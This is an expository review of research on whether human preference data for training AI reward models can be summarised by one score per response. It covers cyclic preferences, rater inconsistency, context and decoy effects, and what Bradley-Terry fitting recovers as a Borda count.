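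How often people show cyclic preferences depends on the gambles they are offered. In an earlier study, 327 people chose among gambles like Tversky's with prizes 100 times larger, and Birnbaum reports that only about 1% had truly cyclic preferences over the three gambles analysed. His 2021 experiment used different gambles, designed to produce cycles in people who pick whichever option will probably pay more. One gamble paid 15, 15 or 3 pounds with equal probability, another always paid 10, and a third paid 27, 5 or 5. The first will probably pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. Each of 22 people answered every question 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed signs that their true preferences had changed between sessions.

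Preferences also seem to drift over time. Birnbaum reanalyzed the data from Regenwetter's 18 students and found that 15 of them had answered more similarly in blocks close together than in blocks far apart. This counts against the assumption in Regenwetter's statistical test that people draw a new preference order for every choice. It is less of a problem for the idea that people's orders change, since a person can keep one order for a while before moving to another.

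### Response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, separate preferences from errors using how long people take to choose. Many experiments have found that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. The method compares how often a person chose A and how often they chose B within a given time, such as one second. If A is at least level at every such deadline and ahead at some, the person prefers A on average:

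$$P(A \succ B)\,F_A(t) \ge P(B \succ A)\,F_B(t) \quad \text{for every time } t$$

Here $F_A(t)$ is the share of A choices that took no longer than $t$. The reasoning is that a fast choice reflects a strong preference at that moment. If preferences for A are at least as common as preferences for B at every level of strength, then the average preference must favour A. Errors can be lopsided, as long as they average to zero.

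This average lets the method handle changing moods. If the loan user assigns every response a utility in each mood, we can average each response's utilities over her moods and rank the responses in a single order by their averages. Changing moods and errors that average out therefore cannot make her average preferences cyclic.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments with gambles, one with 60 participants and one with 30. One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of comparisons, the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60%. The response times confirmed all three preferences, which form a cycle. Another participant's majority choices formed a similar cycle, but the response times left one of the three preferences unsettled.

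On average, the method confirmed 19.2% of each participant's majority cycles in the larger experiment and 39.6% in the smaller one. These are lower bounds on the share that are real, because the rest may be errors or real preferences that the method couldn't confirm. Among loops of options where the times revealed every preference, 19.2% were cyclic in the larger experiment (the same figure by coincidence) and 13.8% in the smaller one.

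Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this conclusive evidence of cyclic preferences, which seems too strong. Their theorem concerns a person's true choice shares and response times, but participants in the smaller experiment saw each pair only 20 times. The participant above chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 12 of 20 comparisons, and someone with no preference would have about a one in four chance of choosing it at least that often. The argument also assumes that strength of preference affects speed in the same way in every mood. If the loan user decided quickly when angry and slowly when worried, regardless of how strong her preferences were, her response times could be misleading.

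Cycles are still a minority by these estimates, even with gambles that researchers chose for studying cycles. In the most common cycles, a person accepts a series of small trade-offs, such as a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, then undoes them all in one large step. A rater might do the same with drafts of a response, repeatedly accepting a few more sentences for a little more detail, then preferring the short original to the final version.

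### Asking raters the same question again

Far less evidence of this kind comes from people comparing chatbot responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one response used stored information about the person. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%.

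Raters agreed with their earlier choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With so few repeated comparisons, this gap could be chance. Even the overall agreement figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and more if some of the ten raters were much more consistent than others. The researchers then built and tested their reward model on only the 291 clear preferences in their data.

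Someone who chose at random would agree with themselves half the time, so 68% shows some consistency, but it doesn't show whether the disagreements come from mistakes or changing preferences. Suppose for simplicity that every disagreement was a reversal and that all pairs were alike. A person with fixed preferences who errs 20% of the time would agree with themselves 68% of the time, because their two choices would differ with probability $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. So would a person who never errs but prefers one response in four moods out of five and the other response in the fifth. A Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of about 1.4 also predicts 68% agreement, since it gives one response an 80% chance of winning each comparison.

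Whichever explanation is right, a reward model given only the text could predict at most 80% of this person's choices. The score can still be accurate if it correctly predicts how often the person chooses each response. If moods cause the changes, a system that was also given the person's mood could predict more of the choices, but no information about the person would help predict random errors.

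### Do raters have preferences to report?

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the answers used to train language models don't express preferences. It draws on survey research from the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes, because the respondent has no opinion but answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The paper distinguishes these from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. It accepts that many raters have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

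Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings, not choices between responses. In the PRISM dataset, people rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if one person had rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The PRISM median is much higher than the overall rate, presumably because the more consistent raters supplied more of the pairs.

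The PluriHarms figure overstates how inconsistent individual people are. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of the seven prompt pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a 15-point difference between their ratings could be correct. For the three equivalent pairs, 29.2% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0.

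In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved the same prompt and response. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement faults and one as a real but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader might find either balanced or evasive. These counts cover only inconsistent pairs, so they don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also relied partly on whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistency on generic content counted as a non-attitude.

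A rater's scores can also change without changing which response they prefer. Someone who gives two responses 80 and 60 on Monday might give them 60 and 40 on Thursday and still prefer the first. Inconsistent ratings are therefore better evidence against using scores to measure how strongly someone prefers a response than against using them to rank responses.

Pure non-attitudes do little harm to a score based on comparisons. If raters have no opinion about two greetings and choose at random, the Bradley-Terry model fairly gives the greetings equal scores. It is more harmful when answers vary with an irrelevant feature, such as surface wording, and training then rewards that feature. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real, weak preference, but they object to treating every inconsistency as a weak preference.

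Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of raters in PluriHarms judged content 13.2 points more harmful on average, and that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. These results may partly reflect how the scale works, since a rater who gives nearly everything 100 will look very consistent. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would produce better reward models.

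### Cycles among responses

A direct test for cycles in one rater's judgements requires the rater to compare all three pairs among three responses, preferably more than once. The usual training data can't provide this because each response appears in only one comparison. Rankings can't reveal cycles either, since a rater who puts nine responses in order has no way to report a cycle, even if their preferences contain one.

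*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) measured how often language models, not people, produce cycles when judging long answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The dataset contains 1.3 million human preferences, but many come from vote counts on Reddit and Stack Exchange, which combine the opinions of many users. When judging three answers to the same question, GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. A judge choosing at random would produce them in 25%.

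Even the highest of these rates doesn't prove that a model or a person has cyclic preferences. Errors on 20% of comparisons would explain 68% repeat agreement, and a rater with a perfectly transitive order who made errors at that rate would produce a cycle in 16% of cases.

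## Does a response's value depend on the alternatives and the setting?

A rater who prefers A to B today may prefer B to A tomorrow, without making a mistake or having cyclic preferences, because the alternatives or the setting has changed. A third response may be on the screen, the rater may be grading responses one at a time instead of choosing between two, or the question may come from someone with a different need.

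Economists usually use "context" to mean the other options on offer. In machine learning, it can also mean a circumstance outside the options. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2018) repeats the example of a viewer who prefers Nicole Kidman to Penelope Cruz in dramas but Cruz to Kidman in Spanish dramas. A developer can give a reward model the film genre and still get one score per response. Giving it the other options is a bigger change, because a response's score could then depend on what it is compared with.

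### Near-duplicates

The Bradley-Terry model extends naturally to a choice among a set $S$ of several responses:

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{r_k}}$$

The ratio of A's share to B's share is $e^{r_A - r_B}$, whatever else is in the set. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) show why people's choices between texts violate it. Suppose a chatbot guesses a person's favourite pet, and half of people love dogs and half love cats. "Dog" and "cat" then deserve equal scores, and "feline" deserves the same score because it means the same as "cat".

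| Options and source of the shares | dog | cat | feline |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat: people and scores agree | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| all three: what people choose | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| all three: what the scores predict | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

People who prefer dogs don't change their minds when a second word for cats is added to the options, but the scores predict that a third of them will. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) notes that transport researchers call this the red bus/blue bus problem. Such cases are common in language because almost any response can be reworded.

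The mismatch can make training reward the worse response. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and raters pick the best of three responses, two of the more popular kind and one of the less popular kind. The 60% split evenly between the two popular responses, so each gets 30% of the choices, while the less popular response gets 40%. The fitted scores then put the less popular response ahead by $\ln(0.4/0.3)$, or about 0.29. If raters had compared it with only one popular response, it would have lost 60–40 and scored about 0.41 lower.

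Good starting models make this worse because they fill the list with answers of the popular kind. Xu and colleagues derive how large a majority must prefer that kind for training to favor it, assuming raters care only about the kind of answer. If the starting model writes the popular kind 80% of the time and raters choose from lists of four, training drives the policy to the other kind unless at least 66% of people prefer the popular one. If raters choose from pairs instead, a bare majority is enough to prevent this.

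They also trained a reward model, built on a small Google language model, on answers to "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from GPT-3.5, which tended to be brief, and GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to prefer the more informative response 70% of the time and the briefer one 30% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred response in about 70% of test cases. When each list held one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%. The simulated raters still chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, but those choices were divided among three responses, so each was chosen only about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the short one.

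Most reward models avoid this problem because they learn from pairs. Rankings avoid it too if the developer splits them into pairs, since "dog" beats "cat" in half of all rankings however many words for cats are on the list. Some other training methods have the problem even with pairs, because they use the policy's probability of writing a response as that response's score. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the policy can word in 10 ways, and 40% prefer an idea with 100 wordings. Each wording of the popular idea becomes 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other, so (ignoring the penalty for drifting from the starting model) the policy expresses the popular idea only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long responses, which have more possible wordings.

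### Decoys and compromises

A near-duplicate takes support from the option it resembles, but a new option can also increase support for an existing one. Suppose the user with the loan question is undecided between the short response A and the thorough response C. We add a decoy that is slightly longer and less thorough than A, but still shorter than C. Hardly anyone would choose the decoy, but it may lead more people to choose A. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. In the related compromise effect, extreme options make a middling one more appealing, so adding a five-page response might make C's single page look moderate.

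*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) explains the attraction effect by how options rank on each quality. Without the decoy, A beats C on brevity and C beats A on thoroughness, so each has one win. With the decoy, A has three wins, because it beats both other responses on brevity and the decoy on thoroughness. C has two, both on thoroughness.

The attraction effect departs from fixed scores more seriously than near-duplicates do. It breaks regularity, which *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* describes as the weaker requirement that adding a new option never increases how often an old one is chosen. Anyone with a fixed order who picks A from three responses would still pick A if one of the other two were removed. So a mixture of fixed orders, such as the loan user's moods, cannot produce the attraction effect.

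Researchers disagree about how often the attraction effect occurs outside the laboratory. Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, describe substantial evidence for attraction and compromise effects in high-level decisions. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found only five studies, including one by Trueblood's team, that reported an attraction effect with options that were not highly stylised, and they could not replicate any of the five. The effect may depend on describing every quality with a number, such as rating a toaster oven's durability at 7.2. According to Frederick and colleagues, it typically disappears when people taste a drink or see a photo of a hotel room. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, cite several studies in which people still show the effect, though a smaller one, when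 judging the size of shapes.

I expect decoys to have little effect on raters, because reading two chatbot answers is more like tasting two drinks than comparing two specification sheets. The usual comparison also has no third response to act as a decoy.

 Direct evidence from people judging chatbot responses is lacking.

Replacing one of three responses can change how a model judge ranks the other two. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models rank three responses, then replaced one and asked again. The order of the other two reversed in 7–17% of cases, depending on the model and the position of the replaced response. Some reversals may reflect a general sensitivity to any change in the text the judge reads.

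### Grading singly or comparing in pairs

If each response had a fixed value that raters could report, grading responses one at a time and comparing them in pairs would give the same order. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this by having thirteen people grade single responses from 1 to 7 and another thirteen compare the same responses in pairs, with ties allowed. With three raters' answers combined, the two methods gave the same result in 40.6% of 500 pairs and opposite winners in 14.2%. In the remaining 45%, one method gave a tie and the other a winner.

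Bansal and colleagues call this an inconsistency problem affecting about 60% of comparisons, but ordinary disagreement between raters could explain much of it. A fourth rater who compared the same pairs as three others matched their combined verdict 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half a match. By the same measure, the grades and the comparisons matched 63% of the time. Because the grades and the comparisons each combined three raters, they should have matched somewhat more often than a single rater does, so the choice between grading and comparing may have had a modest effect.

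The raters' explanations suggest that they attend to different things when comparing responses than when grading them singly. In one example, raters who compared the pair liked the denser response and found the other dull, while raters who graded responses singly marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. However, the paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with graders rewarding density and comparers rewarding accuracy. A few explanations can show that raters' attention shifts, but not in which direction it usually shifts.

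The way people evaluate responses also affects which reward model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on grades from GPT-3.5 and another on its pairwise choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People judged these picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When they compared pairs, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on grades raised it by 5.3. When they graded each response separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0, too close to show which model was better.

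People's grades and comparisons can agree closely when the task is to measure a defined property of a text. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores on one dataset had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Bradley-Terry scores fitted to human comparisons. Raters have more freedom to decide which qualities matter when they give preferences over whole responses.

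Tripathi and colleagues found that style sways model judges much more when they compare two responses than when they grade each one separately. They took the response a judge had ranked lower and had another model make it more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts. This reversed the judges' preference in about 35% of paired comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the preference was inferred from separate grades. When two responses were equally good, the judges gave them the same grade 85–93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons. Comparing responses seems to make judges give more weight to small differences, including irrelevant ones.

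Single grades can also look stable because they are coarse. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference in accuracy between the two methods, partly because many models gave every reply the same grade.

### When raters miss the difference

Raters have limited time, and some differences are easier to see than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds that a rater picks A over B as

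$$\ell_{AB} = \eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,(R_A - R_B)$$

Here $R$ is the value the rater would give a response after full consideration, $\beta$ is how much attention the rater gives the difference, and $\eta$ covers influences unrelated to value, such as a habit of picking whichever response comes first.

If people give every pair the same attention, $\beta$ only rescales the scores and doesn't change their order. A consistent preference for familiar formatting also fits a single score, but that score then measures the preference for formatting as well as value. When attention differs between pairs, the log-odds generally no longer sum to zero around a loop of comparisons, so no single score can reproduce the choices.

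Suppose the loan responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily notice that C runs to a full page, so B beats C with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. A's advantage is its tact, which hurried raters only partly notice, so A beats both B and C with log-odds of only 0.4, or 60% of the time. Most raters prefer the better response in every pair, but Bradley-Terry training ranks B first because B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%. Uneven attention is one reason to expect such reversals in rankings learned from raters.

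More comparisons of the same kind would not fix this, because an even split can mean either that two responses are equally good or that raters missed a large difference, and it is impossible to tell which from the choices alone. When the signal is weak, halving raters' attention also roughly quadruples the minimum number of comparisons needed to tell which response is better.

Response times might help show how much better one response is than another. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. The choices alone gave almost no information about the size of that difference. But judging angles is much simpler than judging advice, and a rater may also decide quickly because they have overlooked something.

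Xing looked for the predicted cycles in 15,001 human votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. No single score per model fits these votes exactly, but the best scores lose only 0.0034 bits of information per vote. Pooling many people and prompts can also create cycles, and the evidence weakens when ties count as half a win, so the votes don't establish that attention is the cause.

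### Who is asking, and why

A plain explanation of a blood test result may be ideal for a worried patient but useless to a doctor. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that for many, perhaps most, pairs of responses, some further fact about the user would reverse which one is preferred. They built a dataset of such reversals. In one example, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and one response discusses nutrition and history while the other discusses economics. A student in a nutrition class needs the first, and a student entering a business competition needs the second.

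They then measured how often a reward model picked the preferred response with and without the context. They did this before and after training the model further on data that included these reversals.

| Test | Original model, no context | Original model, with context | Retrained model, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals, criterion stated | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Reversals, situation described | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
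| Separate dataset with varied instructions | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| Human choices on Chatbot Arena, context guessed | 77.6% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| The same choices, context inferred from the answer | 77.6% | 85.9% | 90.9% |

GPT-4 wrote the reversals, in which the right answer depends entirely on the context and is easy to pick once the context is given. The large gains in the first two rows therefore show how much context can help under ideal conditions. For the real human choices, GPT-4 had to guess the context from the prompt and the responses, and the gain was less than two points. The last row is not a fair test of prediction, because GPT-4 had already seen which response the person chose.

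Pitis and colleagues split the error into two parts. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two responses in the actual context $c$, and let $\hat\Delta$ be the model's estimate. If the model guesses the context to be $\hat c$, then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first part is the error the model would make if it were given the context, and the second is the error from guessing the context wrong. Suppose the plain explanation is worth 1.5 less than a technical one to a doctor. If the model is given the fact that the user is a doctor, it estimates 1.2 less, an error of 0.3. If it assumes the user is a patient, it might estimate 2 more, an error of 3.5. A reward model that judges well in every context can therefore still fail if its input doesn't specify which one applies.

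Some models also failed to use the context they were given. When Pitis and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to rate bad responses higher, it still gave the ordinarily preferred response the higher rating in 86.5% of cases on one test. The retrained model did so in 29.3%. Models have improved since 2024, so current ones may follow such instructions more reliably.

### Can the score take the context as an input?

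Defenders of single scores can reply that the score can depend on the prompt $x$, the user and purpose $z$, and the response $y$. This score, written $r(x, z, y)$, is still one number per response once $x$ and $z$ are fixed. It fully accounts for the difference between the patient and the doctor, provided the reward model's input identifies which of them is asking. It also accounts for the loan user's moods. If the purpose is unknown, the natural score is an average over the likely purposes, although ordinary comparison data do not generally produce that average when the context is hidden.

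Knowing who is choosing also solves the pet example. Cat lovers never choose "dog", whether or not "feline" is on the list, so each group's choices fit its own scores. The problem remains for a person who is torn between dogs and cats and who chooses the animal first, then a word for it. Knowing the user or the purpose would not help predict that person's choice.

Extra inputs may also account for some decoy effects. *Learning What to Want* explains the attraction effect as an inference about the situation. For instance, if two of three responses to a medical question use clinical language, a rater may conclude that the user is a doctor. In experiments in *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, the effect was stronger when the decoy better predicted the outcome people cared about. A rater who already knows the user's purpose has less to learn from a third response.

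When the other options affect which response people choose, the score needs those options as an input. In an example from Pfannschmidt and colleagues, option a scores 0.60 and b scores 0.50 when the third option is c, but a falls to 0.40 and b rises to 0.55 when the third option is d. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which each option's score is the logarithm of its probability of being chosen from that set. Such scores can reproduce any pattern of choices, so a good fit is no evidence that a response has a value of its own. They are also awkward for RLHF, because the policy writes one response for a user who sees no alternatives, and the developer would have to decide which hypothetical alternatives to score it against.

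The scoring model could take as another input whether raters grade responses one at a time or compare them, but the developer would still have to choose which of the two resulting scores to train on. Users usually see only one response, which is a reason to use single grades, but comparisons reveal finer differences.

Raters' uneven attention is harder to account for, because it depends on which two responses they compare. Adding to the reward model's input that the user in the loan example wants to keep her friend does not reveal that raters overlooked A's tact. Giving raters the same information might help them notice it, if it leads them to check how each response would sound to the friend.

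## What does a single score measure when raters disagree?

The user with the loan question may like the tactful response A, while someone who has lost money to friends before may prefer the blunt B. If both work as raters, their choices go into the same dataset, usually without their names. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The most obvious example is the rater's identity, but a lapse in attention or the instructions a rater received can also be hidden context.

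Anthropic told some of its early raters to pick the more helpful of two responses and others to pick the more harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of judgement and on both together. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion, because the type of prompt would otherwise have revealed the criterion. They tested the reward models on 187 pairs, each containing a safe response and a harmful one that a chatbot had been tricked into giving. The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. The combined score is a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness, and nobody decided how to weigh them.

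### The Borda count

The trade-off does follow a rule. Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their average win rate against the responses in the pool, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they still do so when hidden context affects the choices. Voting theorists call this rate the Borda count:

$$\text{BC}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} P(A \succ c)$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses, $P(A \succ c)$ is the share of all raters who choose A over $c$, and a response ties with itself. In an election, the same rule gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below them.

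The proof starts from the point where the training loss is lowest. There, a small change in A's score no longer helps, which happens only if the wins that the scores predict for A add up to the wins that A really gets:

$$\sum_{c \ne A} \sigma(r_A - r_c) = \sum_{c \ne A} P(A \succ c)$$

The same holds for every other response. If A scores higher than B, the scores predict that A does better than B against each opponent, so A's predicted total is higher, and its real total must be too. Developers often add a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order.

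*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the link between fitting the Bradley-Terry model and the Borda count to Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that the choices fit the model. Siththaranjan and colleagues drop that assumption, but they assume unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from the pool, and scores that can be set freely for each response. A real reward model learns from sparse comparisons and computes its scores from text, so its ranking only approximates the Borda count.

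If raters always choose the response they prefer, a response's Borda count is its average position in their rankings, measured as the fraction of the pool that it beats. If a rater goes from mildly liking her favourite response to being delighted by it, its position doesn't change, so its score doesn't either.

### When the vote and the average disagree

Many people would want the score to reflect average utility, meaning how much good a response does on average across everyone who might read it. A rater's deviation is the utility they get from a response minus that response's average utility. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, the score ranks responses in the same order as average utility if these deviations are independent across responses and all follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution, such as a normal or uniform one.

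The condition therefore requires that raters disagree about every response to the same degree, and that a rater's unusual liking for one response not predict their opinion of the others. Real tastes often break the second requirement, since someone who likes one short answer will tend to like others. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the order can still be right when the condition fails.

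Their example of a wrong order is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and 80% of the customers have high incomes. Suppose the information costs each of these users 1 unit of utility, because it takes up space, and gives each of the others 10 units, because it shows them how to pay for college. The average effect is

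$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = 1.2$$

so including the information does more good than harm. But if everyone votes for what suits them, it loses by 80% to 20%, and the fitted score for a response that mentions the grant is about 1.4 lower than for one that doesn't. With these stakes, the information is worth including whenever more than one user in eleven needs it, but it wins the vote only when more than half do.

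Earlier examples showed that the fit can also misorder responses even when the majority is right about every pair. The next table uses utilities that Siththaranjan and colleagues chose. There, the response that the fit ranks first has less than half the average utility of the best one.

| Response | 60% of raters | 30% of raters | 10% of raters | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
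| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Majority votes and average utilities both rank the responses A, B, C. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, while B beats C by 90% to 10%. B's large margin over C gives it a higher Borda count than A.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes the same tendency in terms of weights. If each user's utility is a weighted sum of features and the differences between responses are normally distributed, the fit recovers an average of the users' utilities that gives less weight to users with stronger preferences. The weight depends on the slope of the logistic curve. On a single comparison, a user who would pick one response 99% of the time counts about a twenty-fifth as much as a user who is nearly indifferent.

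Whether this is a fault depends on the case. It hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Unlike a vote, average utility also requires a common scale for different people's gains and losses. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) defend the average on technical grounds in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Comparisons determine each person's scores only up to an added constant, so they can't show which user is worst off, and a policy that tries to help that user has no well-defined target. Adding a constant to one person's scores shifts the average for every response equally, so the ranking of responses stays the same. Shirali and colleagues add that a policymaker might still want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

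### Average utility is not in the data

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot in general reveal which response has the higher average utility, so a better formula for combining the choices would not solve the problem. Their proof needs only two responses, A and B. In one population, half of the raters gain 3 units from B compared with A and the other half lose 1, so B is better by 1 on average. In another, half gain 1 and the other half lose 3, so B is worse by 1. Raters in both populations split evenly between A and B. Any method that uses only their choices must give the same answer for both populations, and it will be wrong for one of them. The same limit applies to a single person's preferences across prompts, because choices don't show which prompt matters more.

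Raters who sometimes make mistakes reveal a little more about how strongly they feel, because they make fewer mistakes when their preference is strong. Suppose two raters each follow their own Bradley-Terry model, and A wins 60% of their comparisons with B overall. The first rater might pick A 90% of the time and the second 30%, which gives score differences of 2.2 and −0.85, with an average of 0.68. Or the first might pick A 99.9999% of the time and the second 20%, which gives differences of 13.8 and −1.4, with an average of 6.2. These two cases look the same in data that don't record which rater made each comparison.

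Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that any method of estimating raters' average score can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even with only two raters, two responses and unlimited comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to the ranking of responses by average score and to any smooth link between utility and choice. With at least two types of rater, anonymous comparisons can't always determine which response has the higher average.

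### Which responses raters compared

If all choices fit a single Bradley-Terry model, the pairs a developer collects affect only how precise the estimates are. When raters disagree, the pairs can also change the ranking. A response's Borda count is an average over the responses it was compared with, so a different set of comparisons can produce a different winner.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater and three responses. The first response is worth 6 to one type and 3 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 9, and the third is worth 4 to both. The second has the highest average, and also the highest Borda count when the third response makes up 2% of the pool. When the third response makes up 4%, the first response has the highest count instead. Raters choose between the first two almost evenly, but collecting more comparisons of the same kind would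 not correct the ranking.

The fit can also favour a response that no rater strongly prefers. In another of their examples, a third of raters love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, yet medium summaries have the highest Borda count because they are nearly everyone's first or second choice. This result might suit a developer who wants a compromise, but not one who wants the highest average utility.

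Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to test how often the pool of opposing answers affects the ranking of real opinions. They estimated how much each political group favoured each answer, then varied how often each answer appeared as an opponent. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, shifting 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. On a question about how likely people were to consider an electric car, the Borda count with even sampling put the third of four answers first, although every group ranked it only second or third. The data are survey answers, not chatbot responses, and the estimates assume a particular model of choice, so the figures show only that such changes are not rare.

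Adding near-copies to the pool can also change the ranking. In the earlier leaderboard example, a copy of one model changed which of the others came first, but a response can also gain from copies of itself. In the table of three responses above, B leads A by 0.60 to 0.57. If the developer adds two near-copies of A, A's average falls to 0.54 because it ties with them, while B's falls to 0.52 because it loses to each of them. A now ranks first, although the raters' preferences have not changed.

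Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit has this weakness and propose a version that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. It can measure similarity by, for example, comparing numerical summaries of the responses' text. They tested both versions on language models' answers to one prompt, with other language models as raters. Adding near-copies changed the standard scores much more than the weighted ones. But more stable scores aren't necessarily more accurate. In the example above, counting the three versions of A as roughly one response would put B back in first place, even though A has the higher average utility.

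A company that enters several versions of its model on a leaderboard can exploit the same weakness. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies how far such entries can raise a model's rank and tries a different weighting. This method provisionally ranks models by how many others they beat head to head, then gives the model at rank $r$ a weight of $1/r$. A more exact version would need every voter's complete ranking, which comparison datasets seldom contain.

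When no set of scores matches the raters' choices, the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted choice shares are closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that raters compared more often (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). Closeness is measured by the information lost when the predicted shares are used in place of the real ones. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise that favours accuracy on common pairs over rare ones.

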